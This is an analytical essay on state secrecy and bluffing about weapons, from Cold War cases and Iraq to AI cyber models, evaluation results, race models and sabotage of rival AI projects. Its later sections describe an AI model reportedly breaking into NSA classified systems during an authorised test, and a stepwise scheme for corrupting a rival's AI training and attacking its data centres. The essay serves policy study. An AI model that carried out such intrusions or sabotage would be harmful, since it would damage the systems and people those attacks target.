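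The Soviet leadership never used these weapons to deter anyone, and it could hardly have done so, because making the threat would have meant admitting to a banned program. The jammer example shows how a ban changes the calculation. With a 20% chance of a countermeasure, the ministry gained 40 from disclosure and expected to lose 20, so it revealed the jammer. Now suppose a treaty bans jammers and a state caught with one would suffer 50 in sanctions and lost agreements. The expected loss from disclosure rises to 70, which is more than the gain of 40, so the ministry should hide the jammer.

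Partial disclosure doesn't solve this problem. A ministry can protect a legal jammer by showing that it blinds radars while hiding how it works, because a rival's engineers need those details to counter it. But if a treaty bans the jammer, the other parties only need to know that it exists to establish a violation, and any useful threat would reveal that.

A state that wants to deter others with a prohibited weapon will therefore usually have to leave the agreement or never join it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, three years before it tested a nuclear device. A state that stays in and cheats will keep quiet, or at most let rumours circulate, so its rivals can't treat silence as evidence of compliance.

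A ban can also make honest states harder to believe. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had only hidden their programme better. From Moscow, a programme that had ended would have looked much the same as one that had become secret.

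### The Homing Overlay Experiment: a plan to fake a hit

The American deception, by contrast, was meant to make a weapon look better than it was. Until the 1980s, missile-defence interceptors carried nuclear warheads because they couldn't hit an incoming warhead precisely (The Eagle, *The Homing Overlay Experiment*, 2007). The US Army wanted to show that an interceptor with an infrared sensor could find a target in space and destroy it by colliding with it. Planning began in 1976, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by Spencer, Walter and colleagues for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. That was seven years before President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", his plan for a shield against Soviet missiles.

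The first three tests, all in 1983, failed. On 10 June 1984 the fourth interceptor destroyed its target about 100 miles above the Pacific, and Reagan's officials presented the result as the first proof that a shield was feasible. In August 1993 four unnamed former officials told The New York Times that the success was a fraud. *Reagan's great lie in the sky* (Usborne, 1993) reports that one of them said "We rigged the test" and claimed that a radio beacon on the target had guided the interceptor to it. The test director replied that the beacons were there only to help people on the ground track the missiles. Caspar Weinberger, who had been defense secretary, called the idea of a deception programme "quite absurd".

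GAO's investigation showed that Weinberger was wrong about the deception programme and that the accusers were wrong about the fourth test. To fool the Soviets, project officials put a bomb on the target that would go off when the interceptor came near, so that a near miss would look like a hit. Stars and Stripes (1994) reported that the officials hoped to influence Soviet views of American missile defence, arms control talks and Soviet spending on countermeasures. But the interceptors missed by too much to fool anyone. The newspaper describes three such failures, while GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) says the department dropped the plan before the third test.

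GAO found that in the fourth test, the infrared sensor guided the interceptor into the target and the collision destroyed it. It found no evidence that a beacon had helped. It also found that officials had made the target easier for the sensor to see, and that they didn't tell Congress about this or the earlier deception plan. GAO considered the change to the target reasonable because the engineers weren't sure how well the sensor would perform. Senator David Pryor, who had asked for the investigation, still saw a pattern of deception.

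Pryor had a point, even if GAO was right about the collision. A real hit on a target made easy to find is good evidence that the interceptor can hit something, but weak evidence that it could hit a Soviet warhead built to be hard to find. Officials can exaggerate a capability by reporting a true test result and leaving out the test conditions.

GAO's investigation didn't cover whether the Soviets were fooled. The Los Angeles Times' 1993 article *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* relayed the former officials' claim that they were, and that the wider deception helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars. Soviet documents give this claim little support. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response to SDI from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. In July 1985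 Soviet leaders approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons, but most of the projects in them already existed. A Soviet commission thought that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

Podvig does describe one quick Soviet reaction to an American test. In 1984 the United States twice tested an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter aircraft, and two weeks after the second test the Soviets decided to build their own. But the American missile was real and wasn't part of SDI.

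Soviet leaders may have most feared an SDI threat that its managers hadn't tried to suggest. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) argues that Moscow worried about lasers in orbit that could attack Soviet territory almost instantly. Design bureaus that wanted money for similar weapons encouraged this fear, while some well-placed Soviet scientists argued that the danger was exaggerated. The June 1984 test and the earlier ones had little to do with orbiting lasers, since they used an interceptor launched from a Pacific island to hit a warhead in space. SDI as a whole alarmed the Soviets and complicated arms control, but there is no good evidence that the June 1984 test, or the failed attempts to fake the earlier ones, changed Soviet behavior.

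The deception may also have made true claims less believable. According to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), the magazine Aviation Week reported in March 1986 that the Pentagon and the CIA were running a disinformation programme covering 15 to 20 weapons projects, including SDI and stealth aircraft. Anyone in Moscow who read this learned that some American information about these projects was false, but couldn't tell from the report which information that was.

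### Iraq: why nobody believed the truth

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and its long-range missiles, and to give them up under supervision. Sanctions would stay until it did. Iraq declared some of what it had. It secretly destroyed much of the rest that summer without inspectors present, and kept poor records. It didn't admit to an offensive biological programme until 1995. By 2002 it was telling the UN that it had no such weapons left, which was essentially true. The United States invaded in March 2003, and it soon became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction (Helfont, 2023, *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*).

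Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for Iraq's weapons, argued in his 2004 report that Saddam Hussein had not made his innocence plainer because he had two conflicting aims. He wanted the UN to lift sanctions, but he also wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988, to stay unsure whether he still had chemical weapons. Any proof good enough for the UN would also have reached Iran. Saddam told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. On this account, he was being deliberately ambiguous, much as in Baliga and Sjöström's model, but towards two audiences.

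In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains much of the same behaviour without relying on Iran. Iraq had cheated, and its leaders had to decide how much to admit. Each new revelation made sanctions less likely to be lifted because it proved the previous declaration false, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. The officials who carried out the decisions made things worse, since they had their own interests and Saddam couldn't fully control them. In a talk on her research, Braut-Hegghammer described disagreements inside the Iraqi state about what to disclose and what to deny.

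The two explanations can both be partly right, but they point to different remedies. If Saddam mainly feared Iran, a guarantee against Iranian attack might have persuaded him to disclose fully, but if he mainly feared the consequences of confessing, he needed a promise that disclosure would end the sanctions. Duelfer's version relies heavily on what Saddam and his officials said after their capture, when a ruler might prefer to describe confusion as strategy. It also fits poorly with Iraq's repeated public denials, which made sense as a way to frighten Iran only if Saddam expected nobody to believe them. Braut-Hegghammer's version more easily explains the denials and the confusion, though Saddam may still have welcomed Iranian doubts once they existed.

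A calculation with invented numbers shows why Iraq's truthful denial achieved so little. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 70% chance that Iraq still has weapons. Iraq would deny having them whether or not it did, so the denial leaves the estimate at 70%. If inspectors have a 40% chance of finding hidden weapons and they find nothing, the estimate falls to 58%. A second clean inspection with the same chance of success lowers it to 46%. But if the government thinks Iraq hides weapons so well that inspectors have only a 10% chance of finding them, one clean inspection lowers the estimate only from 70% to 68%.

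Iraq's past cheating therefore raised the initial suspicion and gave other governments a reason to discount inspections that found nothing. When Iraq admitted in 1995 to a biological programme that it had denied through four years of inspections, it was being more truthful than before, but it also showed how much inspectors could miss. Iraq had also secretly destroyed weapons in 1991, which removed the best remaining way to ease suspicion, because inspectors couldn't count weapons that no longer existed.

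Better proof that Iraq had no secret weapons might not have prevented the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into a security school, which thinks the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. A post at Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, argues, much like the security school, that Washington invaded chiefly to stop a suspected nuclear programme. If that is right, Iraq's inability to prove it had no such programme was disastrous, but if the hegemony school is right, the United States might have invaded anyway.

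### Comparing the four cases

In three of these four cases, the state could have proved a good deal but had reasons not to. Secrets can therefore survive even when some proof is possible, although the missile gap might suggest otherwise.

| Case | Could the state prove the truth? | Whom did it want to influence? | How did the truth come out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Partly, at the risk of exposing its command network | Possibly its own leaders | An insider talked after the Soviet collapse |
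| Soviet biological weapons | Yes, but only by confessing | Foreign governments, which it wanted to keep ignorant | An accident, a defector and then a new government |
| Homing Overlay Experiment | Yes, from the test records | Soviet intelligence | Former officials talked to the press, and Congress ordered an inquiry |
| Iraq | Only with difficulty, after destroying weapons without witnesses | The UN, the United States and perhaps Iran | An invasion and a search |

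States also struggled to mislead one audience without misleading others. US officials did not tell Congress about a deception aimed at Moscow. In Iraq, some of Saddam's own generals believed the country had weapons of mass destruction until he told them otherwise shortly before the war, so officers who might have reassured foreign spies were themselves misled.

These cases are a poor guide to how often deception works, because historians can study only the deceptions that were exposed. Mahnken, for example, limited his study of secret weapons to open and declassified sources and declined to vouch for their accuracy. Suppose states attempt 100 deceptions. Twenty fail at the time and become known, and 8 of the 80 that work come out later. Historians would then know of 28 deceptions, 20 of which failed, so the failure rate would appear to be 71% when it is actually 20%.

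The record also covers some countries better than others. Historians know a lot about Soviet and Iraqi secrets because both governments fell, and about the Homing Overlay Experiment because Congress could demand the Army's records. A government that stays in power and answers to no such legislature may keep its secrets indefinitely. Accurate claims are under-represented too, because case studies of deception rarely include states that truthfully said they had a weapon.

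## What is different when the secret is an AI system?

American analysts settled the missile gap debate by photographing launch sites. Photographs couldn't settle a similar debate about AI, because a trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy to another machine or replace overnight. Five properties of AI systems change what a state gains by hiding, revealing or exaggerating its capabilities, and not all five favor the same choice.

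### Five properties and which way they push

A state can't display software the way the Soviet Union could fly bombers over Moscow, and rivals can't count it, because a row of servers looks the same whatever is running on it. Joe Burton, a security specialist in New Zealand, told Wilner, Babb and Davis for *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* (2021) that nuclear deterrence worked because people knew what a nuclear explosion looked like. He doubted that an AI capability would deter much if its owner couldn't demonstrate it. Even if a rival knows that a state has a strong model, it may not know what the model is for. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models make it cheaper to turn civilian AI to military use, which makes the owner's intentions harder to read.

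Lonergan adds that the owner may not fully understand the system either, because even the engineers who build a model struggle to explain why it gave a particular answer. So a state can exaggerate by accident. A ministry may honestly report that its system passed every test, then find that it fails in combat, where conditions differ. This first property makes hiding and exaggerating easier and a true claim harder to prove.

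Second, a demonstration may show the rival what to patch. Richard Pinch, a former adviser at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, described this to Wilner and colleagues as "educating the adversary". They also report that when European authorities used AI to intercept people-smugglers in the Mediterranean, the smugglers began sending out misleading phone data.

This danger favours hiding, but it applies more to a single software flaw than to a model that finds flaws. Suppose a model has found 50 flaws in a rival's air-defence software, and the state uses one of them in a demonstration. If the rival fixes only that flaw, the state has lost 2% of its stock. If the rival reviews all its software and fixes 20 more, the state has lost 42%. But if the model finds five new flaws a month, the state will replace that loss in a little over four months, so the model is worth more than any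 of the flaws it finds. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict, including two that matter here: that cyber capabilities are short-lived, and that attackers can quickly make new ones.

Proof that a capability is possible also helps rivals build it. This risk of copying, which Allison and Herzog raised, gives states another reason to hide what they have. It is hard to say how strong that reason is, because rivals who catch up after an announcement may already have been close.

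A lead may also last only months. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Two later models beat that trend. If a government had a secret model that matched the best public ones and stopped improving it, public models would at that rate be completing tasks eight times as long after about 14 months. The institute warns that its trend is not a forecast.

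A short lead makes secrecy less valuable, but how much less depends on how quickly the rival can respond. Suppose the rival will catch up in nine months, but could counter the system in six if it learned of it today. By revealing the system, the state gives up only the last three months of its lead. If the lead would have lasted five years, it gives up 54 months. But if the rival can patch its software in a week, the state gives up nearly the whole lead in both cases. A short lead is therefore a reason not to save an AI capability for a war that may be ten years away. It doesn't follow that states should reveal everything, because the deterrent effect also ends when the lead does.

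The fifth property is that outsiders can learn a lot from chips, electricity supplies and public models. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* cites a New York Times report that American experts think China could be several years behind in making advanced chips, even though its best models are only months behind. Such evidence limits how much a state can hide or exaggerate. A state that is building ten huge data centres can't pretend to have no interest in AI, and one with few good chips will struggle to convince anyone that it has trained the world's largest model. But outsiders can't tell from a state's chips how well its models can break into a network.

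Rivals can learn more detail from public models, because they can test close relatives of the models the Pentagon uses. They can also copy some of the public models' ability by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that adversaries therefore don't need to breach the Pentagon's own systems.

### Companies have their own reasons to talk

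Governments don't control all the evidence about their AI capabilities, because private companies do much of the work and many of them need publicity. Chapman (2025), in *Are New Defense Companies Giving Away Sensitive Info Through Marketing?*, describes start-ups that publish technical data, prototypes and plans for future products to attract investors and Pentagon buyers. He says they also exaggerate, because they are under pressure to keep their valuations rising. He notes that during the Cold War the Soviets used contractors' promotional material to estimate what American spy satellites could see, and then hid things from the satellites.

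Chapman thinks that even a product that never works shows a rival which problems American firms are trying to solve and what performance they expect to reach. He wants rivals to be uncertain about how a war would go, which he calls "deterrence by doubt". But exaggerated marketing may also add to that doubt, because a Chinese analyst who watches 50 promotional videos learns where American firms are heading but not which products work. The bluffing calculation suggests another drawback of exaggeration, which is that a rival will be slower to believe an accurate claim if most firms overstate what they have.

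Chapman proposes classifying more technology earlier and giving many more people security clearances, including founders and investors. He invests in defence start-ups, so he would be among those who gained access. His article also does not measure how much rivals have learned from marketing.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, deals with how governments and companies can send believable signals about AI. It describes four costly signals:

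- *Tying hands* means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a commitment to test models.
- *Sunk costs* are paid at the start, for example to build a testing centre.
- *Instalment costs* continue into the future, as when a state agrees to keep accounting for the chips in its data centres.
- *Reducible costs* are paid at the start but can be recovered later. CSET's examples include investment in models whose reasoning people can follow more easily.

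A rival learns more from these signals about what a state intends than about what its AI can do. A testing centre shows that a government takes testing seriously, but not how well its models would perform in a war. The report's more useful argument here is that officials should consider how and through which channel to reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it. A defence ministry could show its system privately to a rival's military attaché, ask outsiders to test it, or let a general hint at it in a newspaper interview. The private showing would keep the details from third countries, but it wouldn't reassure allies who didn't know about it.

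CSET also warns that companies and governments can send conflicting signals, as they did over Anthropic in 2026. In mid-July the US Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control systems by 1 September, according to Hindustan Times. About a month later, the contractors learned they didn't have to do so immediately. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American military networks, was testing Anthropic's most powerful model. A foreign government could have concluded that the model was unimportant, that it was too dangerous to use, or that the US government was undecided.

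### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, announced on 7 April 2026, is the best available example of someone making an AI capability believable without publishing how it works, although Anthropic is a company and its purposes were different from a defence ministry's. Anthropic said it would not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to selected institutions, including the NSA, so that they could improve their defences.

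Outsiders had reason to be suspicious, since an AI company gains customers and investors if people think its model is uniquely powerful. But the AI Security Institute had also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos succeeded on 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

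The institute published these scores without identifying a flaw in anyone's real software. This was close to what Anthony Finkelstein, then the British government's chief scientific adviser for national security, had recommended to Wilner and colleagues, which was to let others know that a capability exists but hide its technical details. The programmer Simon Willison thought the tests supported Anthropic's claims (*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, 2026). The tests were probably more convincing because the institute also reported that Mythos couldn't complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems.

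Nobody defended the simulated networks in the tests, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute said it couldn't be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended system. States would presumably most want to threaten systems of that kind, such as an enemy's military network.

By May the April scores were out of date. A newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. A foreign analyst who relied on the first report would have badly underestimated a model that still had the same name. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, matching the first version of Mythos. OpenAI probably didn't achieve this by learning from Anthropic's announcement, because developing a leading model usually takes longer than a few weeks. The result therefore supports the idea that leads are short more than the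 idea that announcements help rivals copy.

Even with public tests, specialists disagreed about how far ahead Mythos was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some sceptics were judging an earlier version, which was about level with GPT-5.5. Many early comparisons also used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, so they couldn't show how much better the newer version was at developing attacks.

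States then began to use what the company had revealed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the NSA to adapt the model. It isn't clear whether they took part in live operations. The New York Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos to search for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, and was still testing whether the model could break into heavily protected networks. So even the NSA may not have known whether Mythos had the capability a rival would fear most.

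In June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos had got into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours during an authorised test, citing the agency's head, General Joshua Rudd. Letem světem Applem's *AI prolomila systémy NSA během několika hodin?* (2026), an article on a Czech technology site, cautions that the model worked with other specialised tools in a closed test environment and did not attack live systems. If Warner was right, he told America's rivals about both a powerful weapon and a serious American weakness.

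Washington also tried to limit who could use the model. On 12 June, it imposed an export control that forced Anthropic to cut off access to a later model, Mythos 5, and its consumer version, Fable 5, according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. Two weeks later, it partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5. Parts of the NSA also lost access (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The government could no longer hide that such models existed, but it could still make them harder for foreigners to test and copy.

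An official in Tehran could now combine the British scores with press reports that the NSA had the model. He would know roughly what the model could do to a weak network, but not which Iranian networks the Americans had entered. This resembles selective disclosure, though nobody seems to have planned it, and there is no public evidence that it deterred an attack. The announcement also encouraged everyone to fix their software. Anthropic wanted that, but a state planning to use the flaws would count it as a loss.

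A state would find it harder to copy this method with a classified model, because it would have to let outsiders test the model. Anthropic used a tester run by a close American ally, and Beijing might not trust that tester's results. The United States has since set up voluntary NSA testing of new models under an executive order of 2 June, mentioned in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the NSA keeps its results secret, the tests will give Washington more private information without making its claims more credible.

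### What officials say about AI and deterrence

American officials have begun to describe AI as a deterrent, but only in general terms. In August 2026 Emil Michael of the Pentagon said that AI could make US forces more effective and deter potential adversaries, according to Sputnik's *五角大楼：AI或助美军实现“未战先胜”* (2026). The headline says that AI may help the US military win without fighting. Sputnik is a Russian state news agency, so its choice of emphasis needs some caution. It reports that Michael expected AI to help commanders choose the most cost-effective way to use their weapons, which is a claim about efficiency rather than a specific threat.

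On 30 June John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of the best models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He was defending the government's tight control over the models' release, and he didn't say what the United States would do with those capabilities. By Schelling's conditions, his statement isn't much of a threat, because a rival can't tell from it what would happen or how to avoid it.

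Other leaders' best-known statements are about winning the technology race. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping calling for complete self-reliance in AI and Donald Trump promising to do whatever it takes to lead the world in it. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) reports that Chinese military scholars have written about using limited force to show an adversary what China can do. But those scholars were writing about military power in general, and they don't speak for the government.

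### Four capabilities compared

Green and Long's two tests, whether a capability is unique and whether a rival can counter it, give different results for different AI systems. The judgements in the table are inferences from those tests and the evidence above, and nobody has measured them.

| Capability | Could something else do the job? | Could a rival counter it? | What looks best | Confidence |
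|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that finds software flaws | Yes, as other models catch up | One flaw easily, the model with difficulty | Reveal test results and hide the flaws | Moderate |
| An intelligence or targeting aid | Partly, with human analysts | Often cheaply, with false data | Hide how it works | Fairly high |
| A drone swarm | Often, with missiles or aircraft | Yes, but building defences takes time | Reveal it in an exercise and hide the software | Moderate |
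| A project aimed at AI far beyond human ability | Probably not, if it succeeds | Perhaps, before it is finished | Hide how far it has got | Low |

The Mythos case gives some support for revealing what a flaw-finding model can do. The state can prove the ability on a practice network without disclosing the real flaws it has found. Exaggerating is risky if rivals can buy similar models and judge which claims are plausible. The main doubt is whether rivals would respond by using their own models to find and fix thousands of flaws, in which case the state might have done better to keep the ability secret.

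States gain less from publicizing an AI system that aids intelligence or targeting. Darek Saunders of the European border agency told Wilner and colleagues that governments don't publish how they detect things, so people who are caught don't know whether AI, good intelligence or bad luck was responsible. The fear of being caught can deter people even if they don't know about the AI. If they knew what the system looked for, they could feed it false data, as the smugglers did. Lonergan cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that AI may help states deceive each other more than it helps them see clearly. A state might still exaggerate how much its system can see to make a rival waste money on hiding, but the rival may hide so well that the real system stops working.

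A drone swarm is the easiest of the four to show, because people can watch it fly. Sacks argues that revealing a new autonomous weapon in a large exercise may deter more than hiding it, partly because China might conclude that the United States was concealing something even better. That is a guess about how Chinese analysts would react. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, expects adversaries to answer swarms with more autonomy of their own, so the advantage may not last. A display also doesn't prove that the drones are autonomous, because spectators can't see whether they are making decisions. Companies already fly thousands of drones in light shows along routes planned in advance.

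Sacks describes a possible bluff with armed drones that enforce a naval blockade. The defender announces that the drones will automatically attack any ship that crosses a certain line. If the drones work and the attacker believes it, both sides know where the danger begins. If the drones have failed their tests but the attacker still believes in them, the defender has what Sacks calls a "Tripwire Bluff". It deters just as well until a ship crosses the line, and then the defender has no working blockade. Lonergan notes that drones that really are autonomous may make a threat more credible but also make reassurance harder, because the rival can't be sure that anyone could call them off.

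A project aimed at AI far beyond human ability is the hardest to judge, because no state is known to have completed one. Until the project succeeds, the state has nothing to demonstrate and little to deter anyone with. Lonergan doubts that a rival could find reliable signs that such a project was close to success. A state could therefore hide its progress quite well, but not its chips, buildings and power supply. She suggests that rivals could threaten these to influence the state. If the state revealed its progress early, rivals would know when to act, and exaggerating it could provoke sabotage or a faster race before the state had anything to protect itself with.

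## Does believing that a rival is ahead make a state give up, race or attack?

A state that boasts about a powerful AI project hopes its rival will give up. But the rival may race harder or attack the project instead, in which case the state might have done better to keep quiet.

Whether a rival gives up depends on both its chance of winning and what it would lose by being beaten. Suppose racing costs a government 20, and winning is worth 100 more to it than losing. It should race if its chance of winning is above 20%, so a boast that lowers its estimate from 40% to 10% would make it quit. But if it thinks defeat would threaten its survival, so that winning is worth 1,000 more than losing, it should race even with a 3% chance. A state that claims to be close to AI far beyond human ability both lowers its rival's estimate of its chances and makes it more afraid of losing.

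### A race in which cutting corners helps

Emery-Xu and colleagues built a formal model of two states racing to develop a dangerous new technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. Each state starts with a level of capability, which reflects things like its wealth and military budget, and then chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety. The winner uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety. If it fails, a disaster hurts both states equally.

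To a state, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 minus a number called enmity. If enmity is 0.9, a rival's safe win is worth only 0.1, hardly better than a disaster.

Decisiveness is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When it is low, luck matters a lot and a state gains little by cutting corners. The table shows the effect of decisiveness on two states that know they are equally capable, with enmity at 0.9. The figures are calculated from the model's payoffs.

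| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 56% |
| 10 | 73% | 78% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. With unknown information, neither state knows even its own capability. With private information, each knows only its own, and with public information, each knows both. They find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to get ahead. When the race is less decisive and depends mostly on luck, cutting safety gains a state little, so openness does more good than harm. In one of their simulations, with enmity at 0.9, public information becomes riskier than private information once decisiveness passes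 about 6.

### Working through the most decisive race

The arithmetic is simplest in the limiting case, where the state with the better performance always wins. Suppose that enmity is 0.9, that capabilities are public, and that the leader is 0.45 ahead. If the laggard loses, it gets a tenth of the leader's safety. It would rather win than lose as long as its own safety is higher than that, so it is willing to cut its safety to a tenth of the leader's. The leader stays in front only if its safety exceeds the laggard's by no more than its lead of 0.45. The most it can afford is therefore 0.45 plus a tenth of its own safety, which works out at 0.5. In general:

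leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and (gap ÷ enmity)

The leader wins, so the risk of disaster is 1 minus its safety. At enmity 0.9, the risk is 90% with a gap of 0.09, 50% with a gap of 0.45 and zero with a gap of 0.9. Friendlier states need a smaller gap to remove the risk. At enmity 0.3, a gap of 0.3 is enough.

With private information, a state can't respond to the gap because it doesn't know it. It has to judge from its own capability how likely it is to be behind. In the same limiting case, if capabilities are spread evenly from 0 upwards, the rule becomes:

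safety = the smaller of 1 and (own capability ÷ (1 + enmity))

At enmity 0.9, a state with a capability of 1.9 or more takes full care, and weaker states cut corners.

Openness about capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster. If two states have capabilities of 2.00 and 1.91, both take full care while neither knows the other's capability, but the risk rises from 0 to 90% when they learn how close they are. If their capabilities are 1.0 and 0.1, the stronger state cuts its safety to 0.53 while it doesn't know the other's capability, which creates a 47% risk. That risk falls to 0 once it learns that it is far ahead.

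The next table averages the risk over all possible pairs, again with enmity at 0.9 and unlimited decisiveness.

| Range of capabilities | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0 to 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

With the wider range of capabilities, public information doubles the risk. With the narrower range, it is slightly safer than secrecy, even though the race is as decisive as it can be, because no state is strong enough to take full care when capabilities are secret. So openness is dangerous in a highly decisive race only if the states also vary enough in capability that many of them would have felt secure without knowing about their rivals.

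Nobody knows how decisive a race for advanced AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness is usually low early in research and rises as the remaining steps become clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments understood much better what they had to do, and American spending rose drastically. Beliefs about decisiveness can also be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress may add to the risk, and suggest that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival sees the race as decisive.

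### What a believed lie would do

Emery-Xu and colleagues model information as either public or not, so no state chooses to lie, hide or reveal anything. They leave voluntary disclosure and spying to later research, but the model's payoffs can be used to work out what would happen if one state believed another's lie.

In the limiting case, with enmity at 0.9, the state with a capability of 1.0 wins with full safety if both states know the truth, and the state with a capability of 0.1 gets a payoff of 0.1. If the weaker state convinces its rival that it has a capability of 0.91, the stronger state thinks its lead is only 0.09, cuts its safety to 0.1 and still wins, but with a 90% risk of disaster. The weaker state's expected payoff falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

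A bigger lie doesn't help the weaker state. If it claims a capability of 1.9, the stronger state believes itself far behind. In the model's limiting formula, a state that is behind chooses a tenth of the leader's safety, so the stronger state's safety is again 0.1 and the weaker state again gets 0.01.

The lie fails because neither state can drop out of this race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a version in which states pay to compete and may prefer to stay out. If the stronger state did drop out, the boaster could take full care and get 1, so it should tell the bigger lie if it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that its rival will quit. At enmity 0.3, it would need a 41% chance, because it would get 0.7 by being honest and 0.49 if the lie failed. Bitter rivals have more reason to gamble on a boast because they expect little if they are honest and lose, but they also have the least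 reason to believe each other.

### Did the missile race work like this?

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the model to explain the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In their account, Khrushchev hoped that the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind and abandon the race. But he didn't back up his claims, so the Americans had to guess, and they took risks because they thought they were weak. They suggest that credible disclosure could have prevented the race.

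This is a reasonable account of why the boast failed, but the case fits the model loosely. Khrushchev couldn't have proved a lead he didn't have, and honest disclosure would have shown how few missiles he had. The missile race was also mainly about how many missiles each side had, whereas the states in the model take risks with the safety of a new technology. The paper also places the boast about sausages three years too early, which makes the boast look more like the start of the scare than it was.

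The paper's other cases are closer to the model in some ways. The Americans learned from Sputnik that the Soviets were slightly ahead in building satellites, and launched their own four months later, after a failed attempt. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. Secrecy may be why, as the paper argues, but South Africa's neighbours could hardly have built a bomb anyway.

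The atomic bomb is a better example of a race that began with a mistaken belief. American scientists feared that Germany would build one first, though Germany hadn't tried to make them think so. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein as saying later that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Both the bomb project and the missile race continued after the mistaken beliefs that had helped to start them were corrected.

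### Attacking a project before it succeeds

A state that fears losing could also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers will sabotage any rival project that seems likely to produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Other states would feel threatened by such a project because a government that controlled superintelligence might dominate them, and one that lost control of it might endanger everyone. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think the AI superpowers are already in this position.

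Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to escalate in steps. Spies would first find out about the project. Insiders or hackers could then quietly spoil its training, so that the finished model performed badly and nobody knew why. If that failed, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Defending against this would be very difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

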